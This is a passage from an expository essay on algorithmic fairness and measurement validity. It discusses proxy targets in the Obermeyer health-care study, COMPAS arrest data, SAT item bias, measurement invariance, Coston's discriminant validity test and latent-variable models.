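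That accuracy, however, applies to the corrected world. Suppose discrimination has lowered a woman's income, so that she has a 70% chance of repaying a loan but would have had a 90% chance in the fair world. A lender that used the corrected figure would, on this view, treat her as she deserves, but it would also be offering her a loan with a 30% risk of default. The correction suits an interview better than a loan, because a candidate loses little by being interviewed. Even a lender that fully accepts the moral case for WAE may need her actual chance of repaying to judge whether the loan would do her good.

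## What has happened when proxies replaced constructs?

An organization that relies on a proxy usually has no better evidence of the construct to check the proxy against. Health care is a partial exception, because medical records contain diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills.

### Cost of care and need for care

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used one at a large academic hospital. The construct was need for care, and the proxy was the total cost of a patient's care over a year, which the algorithm predicted from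 the previous year's insurance claims without using race.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, but not when judged by illness. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, with Black patients costing $5,147 a year at the median score and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

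Individual fairness requires that equally sick patients get similar scores. An algorithm can meet this requirement even if patients with the same score are sicker in one group than in another. Suppose every patient has either three or five conditions, and the algorithm gives a high score to three-quarters of those with five and a quarter of those with three, whatever their group. It then treats equally sick patients alike. But if 20% of one group and 40% of the other have five conditions, the high scorers average about 3.9 conditions in the first group and 4.3 in the second. Black patients in the study had more conditions overall (1.9 on average, against 1.2), so some of the gap in sickness at equal scores could have arisen this way.

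Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. An accurate prediction of cost will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient. All of these patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poor patients may still lack transport or time off work, and that race can affect how doctors and patients deal with each other. In one randomized trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

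A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it. The Black patients made fewer outpatient visits. If more of their illnesses went undiagnosed as a result, the count understates the gap in need.

The study's best-known figure is that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. To find out what a different target would achieve, they trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data and looked at the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile:

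| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Patients in that group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. Someone who thinks the programme exists to save money might count the lower share of spending as a loss, and the researchers grant that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose.

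Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer planned to build such improvements into a future version.

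In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) studied what to do when cost is the only target available. They used a synthetic version of the hospital's data to train two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more high-need patients at every programme size, and enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, so removing it brought the predictions closer to need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes how to choose between targets before building a full model, and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table.

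Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, still uses predicted spending to set payments to private plans, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*. Spending is closer to the construct there, because the payment is meant to cover what a plan will spend. But if plans have spent too little on a group in the past, predictions based on that spending will also be too low.

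### Arrests and offences

Courts and prisons that use risk scores want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show who was arrested. Tools that predict rearrest are still in common use, including in Britain. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) puts the best model's accuracy at just under 70% over one or two years. It also reports that evaluators have declared many of these tools objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same prediction. This applies individual fairness to the records, so it relies on the WYSIWYG assumption that arrest records closely reflect who commits crimes.

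Both sides of the dispute over COMPAS also accepted arrest data without question. ProPublica found unequal error rates among more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It counted new charges within two years as reoffending, the same benchmark that COMPAS's developers used.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Chouldechova's reoffending rates come from the same data and are probably too high as well. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so the finding of unequal errors stands. Neither side in the dispute had records of crimes that led to no arrest.

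*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) compared arrests with crimes known to the police. It focused on violent crime because other researchers had considered arrests for violence the least biased measure of offending. The data cover about 3.5 million incidents in 16 American states from 2007 to 2016, each with one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The table shows how often the police made an arrest.

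| Crime | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, especially for robbery and assault. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes took place. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in Nashville, and within each city they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate brought down the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

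Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 50% chance of committing a simple assault that the police hear about. Their chances of being arrested for it are 13% in Memphis and 27% in Nashville. A tool that predicted arrest perfectly would put them 14 percentage points apart, although the distance between them in the construct is zero. A tool that ignored the city would give them the same score, but one past arrest would still indicate more past assaults in Memphis than in Nashville.

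Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The researchers can't use the data to separate these effects from differences in how police departments record crimes. When they adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of an offender's race changed in size and even direction depending on which crimes they examined. They conclude that a simple correction for race could make the scores worse.

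Their data also leave out unreported crimes, and a national survey suggests that only about two in five violent victimizations were reported to the police in 2019. The data also exclude drug and traffic offences, which police often discover through patrols and stops. Other research finds that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these offences.

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to fill in the missing offences. They calculated how four tools in current use, none of them COMPAS, would score 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people matched by age, sex and arrest record, Black people scored higher than white people by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range, so the tools looked nearly even-handed.

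They then estimated how many crimes each group had committed, using

crimes = arrests / arrest rate.

If police made 30 arrests in each of two groups, but caught one offence in ten in the first and one in five in the second, the groups committed about 300 and 150 offences. The researchers took arrest rates per offence from national surveys in which people report their own drug use and drunk driving, and victims report crimes against them. They spread the estimated extra offences among the people in the Texas records and matched those people again, this time by offences. The gap between Black and white people rose to between 4.5 and 11.0 points.

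Of the studies of arrest discussed here, this one comes closest to comparing people who are alike in the construct, and it suggests that the tools treat them differently. But the extra offences are simulated, and nobody knows which individuals committed them. The arrest rates are national, while the people all come from one county. Zilka and colleagues think they have probably undercounted unobserved crime.

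The two studies seem to disagree about which race arrest records disadvantage. This may be partly because Zilka and colleagues include drug offences and drunk driving. Together, the studies make it hard to defend WYSIWYG for arrests, but neither gives courts a correction to apply to a particular defendant. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) attributes COMPAS's bias to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. This is plausible, but the size and even the direction of the resulting error for Broward County defendants depend on unrecorded offences.

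A court therefore can't switch to a better target, as the hospital's researchers did, but it can still choose the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again but may be less likely to offend again, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police. Adding the neighbourhood to a model would then improve its predictions of arrest and worsen its predictions of crime.

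They tested this on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, using real arrests and simulated offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age with the same record, and hurt when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. Whether to drop an input therefore depends on an assumption about offending that the arrest data can't confirm.

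It is also unclear how much COMPAS measures besides youth. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tested whether the score predicts rearrest better than it predicts being under 25. Counting ties as half, COMPAS scores a person who was rearrested above one who was not about 70% of the time, and a person under 25 above an older person about 69% of the time. The test could not establish that COMPAS predicts rearrest better, and Coston treats this result as inconclusive. Young people may well reoffend more often, so a link with age is not a fault in itself. The worry is that two people with different propensities to offend might get similar scores mainly because they are the same age.

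Coston also gives the example of benefit fraud in Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent claims and used inaccurate claims as the proxy. Fraud requires intent, so the proxy put claimants who had made an honest mistake in the same category as those who had lied. Investigations later found that the system made more errors for some age and disability groups. An honest claimant's complaint is that the system should have distinguished them from a fraudster, but individual fairness would not forbid treating the two alike, because it only limits differences in treatment.

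### Admissions and academic promise

St George's Medical School in London assessed applicants with an algorithm trained on past admissions decisions. The construct was an applicant's suitability, and the proxy was whether earlier selectors would have chosen that applicant. The algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Coston cites this case as a reason to check whether an admissions model predicts sex or race instead of success.

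Coston ran that check on data from American law students. The model used college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school admissions test, to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The table shows how often the model would correctly rank a random pair of students, one from each side of a division. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Division between the two students | Correct rankings |
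|---|---|
| Higher or lower first-year grades | 63% |
| Higher or lower overall law school grades | 65% |
| Passed or failed the bar exam | 76% |
| White or non-white | 89% |
| Male or female | 50% |

The model was not given anyone's race, but it separated white from non-white students far better than it separated stronger from weaker ones. Coston then adjusted the predictions separately for each outcome so that differences in how common the outcomes were would not distort the comparison. Race was still the best-predicted outcome for 91% of the students. A second model, trained to keep another algorithm from predicting race, also failed the test.

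This gives an admissions office good reason to re-examine what such a model measures. It doesn't show that equally promising applicants got different scores, because nobody observed their promise. Unequal schooling could have left the groups differently prepared for law school, in which case even accurate scores would differ by race. Hertweck and colleagues describe this as a gap between potential and ability, which arises before measurement begins. The sample was 93% white, and some non-white students were missing from it.

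The outcomes may also be flawed measures. Coston notes that a student's grades and bar result can depend on the school attended. Law schools select students partly on the scores the model uses, so a student with a high score is likely to have strong classmates. If professors grade students against each other, that student may get average grades. The scores would then seem to predict success poorly, even if they measured readiness well. The bar exam doesn't grade students against their classmates, and the model predicts bar results better than grades, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

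The same problem complicates the debate about undergraduate admissions tests. Several selective American colleges, including MIT and Dartmouth, suspended their test requirements during the pandemic and later restored them, arguing that scores help identify students who will do well. Critics reply that scores also reflect family income and schooling. Both claims can be true, since a score may predict grades and still be affected by an applicant's background.

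Individual fairness requires comparing applicants who are equally able but come from different backgrounds. Colleges can approximate this comparison by following students who had the same test score. If those from poorer schools later earn better grades than the rest, the test probably understated their ability. If they earn the same grades, the test predicted grades equally well for both groups, but this rules out bias in the test only if the grades are fair. Ben, whose school did not drill its pupils, might start college less practiced at exams than Ana and get lower first-year grades for the same reason that he got a lower test score. The test would then look accurate, even though both his score and his grades understated his ability.

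## How can one test whether a measurement captures its construct?

Nobody can compare Ana's test score directly with her ability, but researchers can check whether the score has the properties a measure of ability should have. For example, it should stay about the same while her ability does, and it should be consistent with other evidence of what she can do. Jacobs and Wallach adapted a set of such checks from the social sciences, where researchers group them under reliability and validity.

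### Reliability and validity

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives similar results while the construct stays the same. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with teacher effectiveness, which many American school districts estimate from changes in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher could improve that much in a year, but it is very unlikely after 26 years in the job, so the measurement was probably unreliable.

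Reliability matters for individual fairness because it affects how much the scores of equally able people differ. Suppose a score equals the construct plus a random error of the same typical size for everyone. One person who takes the test twice gets two separate errors, and so do two equally able people who each take it once. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.07 in both cases. A college can therefore estimate how much equally able people's scores tend to differ by testing the same people twice, without knowing anyone's ability. But retesting can't reveal an error that recurs, such as the points Ben loses because his school didn't drill him.

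*Construct validity* also concerns errors of this second kind. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree.

| Aspect | What one checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the results look plausible | A jump from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content validity | Whether the measure includes what belongs to the construct and nothing else | Good teaching involves more than raising test scores |
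| Convergent validity | Whether it agrees with sound measures of the same construct | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant validity | Whether it also captures other constructs | Socioeconomic status is related to gender, but a measure of it that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts related things that did not go into it | Measurements of height should help to predict weight |
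| Hypothesis validity | Whether it supports well-founded theories about the construct | Measured status should be related to health |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it | Schools teach to the test |

Content, convergent and discriminant validity matter most for comparing individuals. Income has weak content validity as a measure of socioeconomic status because it gives a wealthy artist with low earnings a similar score to someone who is poor. Checking content validity also requires defining the construct, and Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) argue in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* that developers of fairness benchmarks for generative AI often skip this definition.

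Convergent validity can mislead when measurements share a flaw. COMPAS would probably agree with other risk scores that use arrests, because they share its proxy. Likewise, two admissions tests that both reward drilling could agree closely about Ana and Ben and both be wrong.

Discriminant validity is hard to judge because the constructs themselves can be related. One widely used teacher-scoring system gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils and English learners. Jacobs and Wallach grant that better teachers may have chosen other schools, but they think it far more likely that the scores reflect social inequality. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. In the health-care case, researchers could go further because they had records of illness to compare with the cost of care.

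### The same ability, the same scores

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a precise condition for comparing people from different groups. A test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores whatever their group. If X is the score, θ the construct and g the group, the condition is

p(X | θ, g) = p(X | θ).

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, work with a simple model of a test:

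X = τ + λθ + error.

Invariance then requires both groups to have the same starting point τ, the same slope λ and the same spread of errors. The test that lowered every score in group 2 by 0.10 violates invariance because τ is lower for that group. A test that is right on average for both groups but noisier for one also violates it, because the spread differs.

Under measurement invariance, equally able people from different groups have the same chance of passing any cutoff. This comes close to individual fairness, but it covers only the groups researchers choose to compare. Suppose that at every level of readiness, the same share of people in each of the two groups took the test in a second language. The test could then be invariant between the groups and still lower Iris's score by 0.20. Researchers would find this effect only if they compared people by language.

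Many studies of bias instead follow students after admission and ask whether those with equal scores earn equal grades in every group. The previous section noted that this check depends on fair grades. Even with fair grades, it can mislead when a test contains random error and the groups differ in average ability. High scorers have, on average, been somewhat lucky, so the best estimate of a person's ability lies between their score and their group's average:

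estimated ability = group average + r × (score − group average),

where r is the test's reliability within the group. Suppose r is 0.8, and the groups' true averages are 0.60 and 0.50. For a score of 0.70, the estimate is 0.68 in the first group and 0.66 in the second. Students from the second group will then tend to earn slightly lower grades than others with the same score, although the test measures both groups equally well.

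If students from these two groups with equal scores earned equal grades, the test would have to underestimate the second group. Borsboom and colleagues therefore prefer measurement invariance as the definition of an unbiased test. They add that American studies often find that minority students earn lower college grades than their scores predict, which some researchers interpret as bias in the students' favour. A perfectly invariant test could produce the same pattern if the groups' true averages differed, and so could other causes, such as what happens to students at college. Predicting test scores from grades instead might even show bias *against* minority students in the same data.

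### The dispute over SAT questions

Psychometricians also look for bias one question at a time. A question shows *differential item functioning*, or DIF, if people from different groups with the same total score answer it correctly at different rates. One measure of it is

DIF = Σ w(s) × [P₂(s) − P₁(s)],

where P₁(s) and P₂(s) are the shares of each group answering correctly among people with total score s, and w(s) is the share of group 2 with that score. Suppose 60% of group 2 has a low total score and 40% a high one. In group 1, 50% of low scorers and 80% of high scorers get a certain question right. If the question worked in the same way for group 2, 62% of that group would get it right. If only 57% do, the DIF is −0.05.

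The SAT's verbal questions, Friedler and colleagues' example of structural bias, have long been disputed. The dispute began with a 2003 paper by Roy Freedle, whom Inside Higher Ed identified as a researcher at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the SAT. Freedle reported that, among students with the same total score, Black students did better than white students on hard verbal questions and worse on easy ones. He proposed giving colleges a second score for minority students, based only on the harder half of the test. According to Santelices and Wilson's *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits* (2015), Freedle thought this could raise some students' verbal scores by 200 to 300 points and cut the average gap between white and minority students by a third.

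Neil Dorans, also of ETS, found a mistake in the calculations. Freedle had left out people who skipped a question when calculating the percentage who answered it correctly. If 40% of a group answers correctly and half the group skips the question, this method gives 80%. Correcting the mistake greatly reduced the effect.

In *Unfair Treatment?*, Santelices and Wilson (2010) re-examined the claim with later SAT data from California and concluded that verbal questions do work differently for Black and white students. They relied on the correlation between a question's DIF and the share of all students who answered it correctly. A negative correlation means that Black students did relatively worse on easier questions, as Freedle had reported. The strongest correlation they found was −0.41.

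In *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, Dorans (2010) replied that the same questions had given a correlation of only −0.14 in another Californian sample, where students took the sections in a different order. The Californian samples each included only about 700 to 900 Black students. With nationwide data on 227,931 white and 28,753 Black students, Dorans found a correlation of −0.18 for these questions, using the share of Black students who answered correctly. The correlation for an earlier edition of the test was −0.02.

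Individual questions also showed little DIF. In the nationwide data it ranged from −0.09 to 0.06, and ten questions with a DIF of 0.10 would change a student's total score by one question in all. Of 468 verbal questions that ETS used in 1999, 452 were in ETS's lowest DIF category. The only question in the highest category favoured Black students.

Dorans had an interest in defending his employer's test, but the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Dorans accepts that the correlation exists. Santelices and Wilson accept that the pattern is less common than Freedle reported, and they also found that Freedle's revised score was not significantly better than the ordinary score at predicting college results or improving minority students' chances of admission. Some critics attribute the pattern to guessing on hard questions. The evidence supports a small difference in how some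 questions work, which makes SAT verbal questions a weak example of structural bias.

These figures cannot show whether the whole test understates Black students' ability. DIF is measured among people with the same total score, so a group that does worse on some questions has to do better on others. This is why average DIF in the nationwide data was 0.00. *A Different View on DIF* (2010) describes DIF as questions changing *relative to each other*. If every question were equally unfair to one group, none would show DIF.

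### Equal measurement, unequal errors

A test that satisfies measurement invariance can still lead a college to make more mistakes about one group than another. Borsboom et al. proved this after finding that several of their colleagues expected the opposite.

In a version of their example, a college wants everyone whose ability is above 0 and admits everyone who scores above 0 on a test. The score equals ability plus a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. All the applicants qualify, with an ability of either 1 or 2. Regardless of group, an applicant with ability 1 has a 16% chance of scoring below 0, and an applicant with ability 2 has a 2% chance.

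| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share at level 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Share at level 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Able applicants whom the college rejects | 5% | 13% |

The college treats equally able applicants the same in both groups. Yet it wrongly rejects applicants from group 2 more than twice as often as those from group 1, because more of group 2's applicants are close to the cutoff, where a little bad luck is enough to get a qualified applicant rejected.

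The general result assumes that abilities have a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both groups but different averages. The group with the higher average then has a larger share of its able applicants admitted, and a larger share of its admitted applicants are able. The college rejects a larger share of the unsuitable applicants from the other group. Borsboom and colleagues simulated two groups one standard deviation apart, with a college that admitted the top 5% or 25% of all applicants. The groups differed by 5 to 10 percentage points in the share of able applicants admitted and, when the test was less reliable, by up to 20 points in the share of admitted applicants who were able.

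Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected a reversed inequality in the original treatment of groups with different spreads. They also showed that the conflict arises for many distributions besides the bell curve, provided that the chance of acceptance rises with ability and is the same for equally able people whatever their group. Chouldechova's result, discussed earlier, showed that predictive parity fails when error rates are equal, whereas here the error rates are usually unequal because the test treats equally able people alike.

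Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence that a measurement is biased. A college could equalize them by setting a separate cutoff for each group, but equally able applicants from different groups would then have different chances of admission. This conflict disappears only if the groups have the same distribution of ability, as WAE assumes.

Borsboom and colleagues lean toward keeping one cutoff. They quote the statistician Howard Wainer, who accepts using group averages to make a diagnosis more accurate but not to decide a contest. They worry, though, that a higher failure rate among admitted members of one group could feed prejudice. They suggest using a test with more questions suited to people near the cutoff, where most mistakes happen. In their simulations, a more reliable test narrowed the gap between groups in the share of admitted applicants who were able, but it hardly changed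 the gap in the share of able applicants who were admitted until the test was almost perfect.

### Does a model predict race better than grades?

Coston turned discriminant validity into a statistical test for predictive models. The test checks whether a model predicts the outcomes it should, such as law school grades, better than it predicts something it should not, such as race.

Coston first calibrates the model's scores on a set-aside group of students, fitting a separate curve for each outcome. One curve converts a score into the probability that a student will get above-median grades, and another converts the same score into the probability that the student is white. Coston then computes a loss for each student and outcome. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to what turned out to be true, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 50% gives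 a loss of 0.69.

Coston then ranks each student's losses on the four outcomes from 1 (best predicted) to 4 (worst predicted). If the model tended to predict race neither better nor worse than the other outcomes, race's average rank would be 2.5. Coston repeatedly shuffles each student's losses among the four outcomes to see how far chance alone moves that average. The model passes only if race's average rank is higher than chance can plausibly explain.

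Under this design, a bad model has at most a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that a good model fails has no such limit. Suppose that with a small sample, only 40 of 100 good models pass, along with 5 of 100 bad ones. Of the 155 models that fail, 60 would be good. Coston therefore treats a failed test as inconclusive and suggests collecting more data before rethinking what the model should predict.

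Coston also tested a third model, trained to hide gender from a second algorithm. The table compares it with the ordinary model and the one trained to hide race.

| Model | Correlation with first-year grades | Correlation with race | Correlation with gender | Test on race | Test on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.00 | Failed | Passed |
| Trained to hide race | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.01 | Failed | Passed |
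| Trained to hide gender | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.00 | Failed | Passed |

The model that hides race failed the test, although someone who looked only at correlations might have approved it because its predictions correlate more strongly with grades than with race. Without calibration, both this model and the ordinary one would have passed.

A lack of *statistical power*, the chance that a test will detect a difference that exists, doesn't explain this result. Because 93% of the students were white, the data contain few non-white students from whom to learn how well a model separates them from the rest. But the ordinary model predicted race better than any other outcome for nearly every student, so a larger sample of the same kind would only have confirmed the failure.

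The imbalance does more damage by making some outcomes much easier to predict than others, even after calibration, which is supposed to remove the effect of how common each outcome is. A model with no information about individual students could give each one a 93% chance of being white, and its average loss would be about 0.25. For above-median grades, it could do no better than 50%, a loss of 0.69. Its loss would be 0.44 lower on race than on grades, and it would predict race better than grades for 93% of the students. The gap between grades and race for the ordinary model was 0.50.

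Another result in Coston's paper supports the same conclusion. Given one student from the highest family-income category and one from outside it, the model ranked the two correctly 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet after calibration, its loss was lower on income than on grades for 92% of the students. Only about 8% of students were in the top category, so predicting "not in the top category" was nearly always correct.

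The concern about race remains despite this objection, because the ordinary model correctly ranked 89% of pairs of one white and one non-white student, a figure that doesn't depend on how many students are white. But the failed test adds little evidence for that concern. A better comparison might measure how much the model improves on the empty prediction for each outcome. The passed test for gender is more convincing, since gender and above-median grades both divide the students fairly evenly. For COMPAS, the failure on age may also be partly due to base rates, because fewer defendants were under 25 than were rearrested.

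### Proxies in a single decision

Coston's test concerns a model's predictions over many people, but a rejected applicant may want to know whether a proxy affected one decision. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) addresses this with Friedler and colleagues' spaces and a kind of logical explanation. Such an explanation is a set of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any feature were removed from the set.

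Their example uses a simplified set of German credit records. A model rates a man called Yahya a good risk, and the explanation includes his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his plan to buy a car and his single status, but not his gender. However, the records contain no women who are both single and borrowing for a car, so among real applicants the explanation fits only men. Sonna and Grastien count this as proxy discrimination.

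Sonna and Grastien then ask whether the decision was fair, which for them depends on *aptitude*, their term for a construct relevant to the task. They assume that each aptitude shows up as one set of features in men and a corresponding set in women. Yahya's counterpart is a woman who isn't single and has the same age, savings and loan length. The model rates her a good risk too, so they conclude that it treated Yahya fairly despite the proxy.

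This usefully separates the presence of a proxy from unfair treatment. But the conclusion depends on assuming that a single man buying a car corresponds to a woman who isn't single, which the credit records can't confirm. If the two differ in creditworthiness, their equal ratings don't show that the model treats equals alike. The rule about women and cars is also only a pattern in one data set. Single women do borrow to buy cars, and the model might behave differently for them.

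### A shift that leaves no trace

The difficulty with the assumed correspondence is a general one. A standard model of test questions, the Rasch model, makes the chance of a correct answer depend only on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Suppose a test is equally hard for both groups, and group 2 is 0.5 less able on average. Suppose instead that the groups are equally able but every question is 0.5 harder for group 2, perhaps because of how its schools taught the material. The differences between ability and difficulty are the same in both cases, so each pattern of answers is as likely in one case as in the other. Neither retesting nor an analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) can distinguish the two cases. Later grades can't either if college exams are harder for group 2 by a corresponding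 amount.

Researchers can make progress by assuming that some questions, or some other records, are free of the shift, but the answers alone don't identify which ones. They can also run experiments, such as drilling randomly chosen pupils at Ben's school to measure how many points drilling adds to their scores. Someone would still have to decide whether the drilled pupils had become more able or only better at the test.

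## Can constructs be inferred from several measurements?

A college that has a test score, school grades and a teacher's rating for every applicant doesn't have to choose one of them to stand for readiness. It can use a *latent-variable model*, which treats all three as noisy effects of one hidden attribute and works backwards to estimate that attribute. A simple version for two groups is

X_k = θ + b_kg + e_k,

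where X_k is an applicant's score on measurement k, θ the applicant's readiness, b_kg the bias of that measurement for group g, and e_k random error.

The model assumes that the errors in different measurements are independent. Everybody in a group has the same bias, so if their scores on different measurements tend to rise and fall together, differences in readiness must be the cause. Suppose the scores on each measurement have a variance of 0.02, and any two measurements have a covariance of 0.01. The covariance is then the variance of readiness, and the remaining 0.01 of each measurement's variance comes from error. The college can therefore work out that readiness and the errors each have a standard deviation of 0.10 without seeing anyone's readiness.

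To estimate one applicant's readiness, the college averages the three scores and, as in the previous section's formula, pulls the result toward the mean. With these numbers, the best estimate lies three-quarters of the way from the mean to the applicant's average. If the mean is 0.50 and there is no bias, an applicant who averages 0.70 gets an estimate of 0.65.

Independence is a strong assumption. If practice at exams raises both grades and test scores, the model will count the effect of that practice as readiness.

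### One missing number

Suppose group 2 scores 0.10 lower than group 1 on average. The model fits these scores equally well with a true gap of 0.10 and no bias, with no true gap and a bias of 0.10 against group 2, or with anything in between. It also fits them equally well with a true gap of 0.20 and a bias of 0.10 in group 2's favour.

More measurements don't help, because each one adds its own bias. Suppose group 2 is behind by 0.10 in grades, 0.15 on the test and 0.10 in teachers' ratings. Each row of the table fits all three differences exactly.

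| True gap | Bias in grades | Bias in test | Bias in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The college does learn that the test is 0.05 harsher on group 2 than the grades are, since this is true in every row.

The Rasch model in the previous section had the same problem. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes it for a more general model, in which some questions separate strong from weak candidates better than others. With at least three questions and very large groups, the split between true gap and bias is the only ambiguity in this model. The college is therefore missing only one number, which plays the same role as Yeom and Tschantz's α.

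### Ways to supply it

One way is to find an *anchor*, a question or measurement known to be unbiased. If the college knows that grades are fair, only the first row of the table is possible. But a wrong anchor gives a wrong answer that fits the data just as well. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five questions. Three are fair, and the other two are easier for one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 on the scale of the Rasch model. If researchers use the question that is easier by 0.8 as the anchor, the three fair questions appear harder for that group by 0.8, and the estimate of the group's ability rises by 0.8.

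Without a known anchor, researchers can assume that most questions are fair. Chen and colleagues estimate the true gap as the value that minimizes the sum of the absolute biases. This estimate is correct if all questions separate candidates equally well and more than half of the questions are unbiased. In the table above, the method selects the first row, where the sum is 0.05. Chen and colleagues note that the assumption suits a testing company looking for a few bad questions to revise or remove. It is less suitable for deciding whether a whole test is fair. Drilling could raise Ana's chances on every question, and researchers using the method would then attribute the advantage to ability.

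An outside measurement can also supply the number. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) aims to recover a true outcome from a biased record by using other measurements that the source of the bias doesn't affect. A laboratory result might be such a measurement for a hospital whose bills reflect access to care. The college would need a measurement that depends on readiness but that drilling can't change.

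Finally, the college can assume WAE, which sets the true gap at or near zero and selects the last row. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* makes this assumption in its admissions model, where both groups have the same distribution of skill. The college in that model also knows the average bias of every measurement and subtracts it.

### Knowledge in law school

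Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used a latent variable to predict first-year law school grades. They call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership affects changing accordingly. If race affects test scores, a fair prediction has to use something that race doesn't affect, rather than simply the scores.

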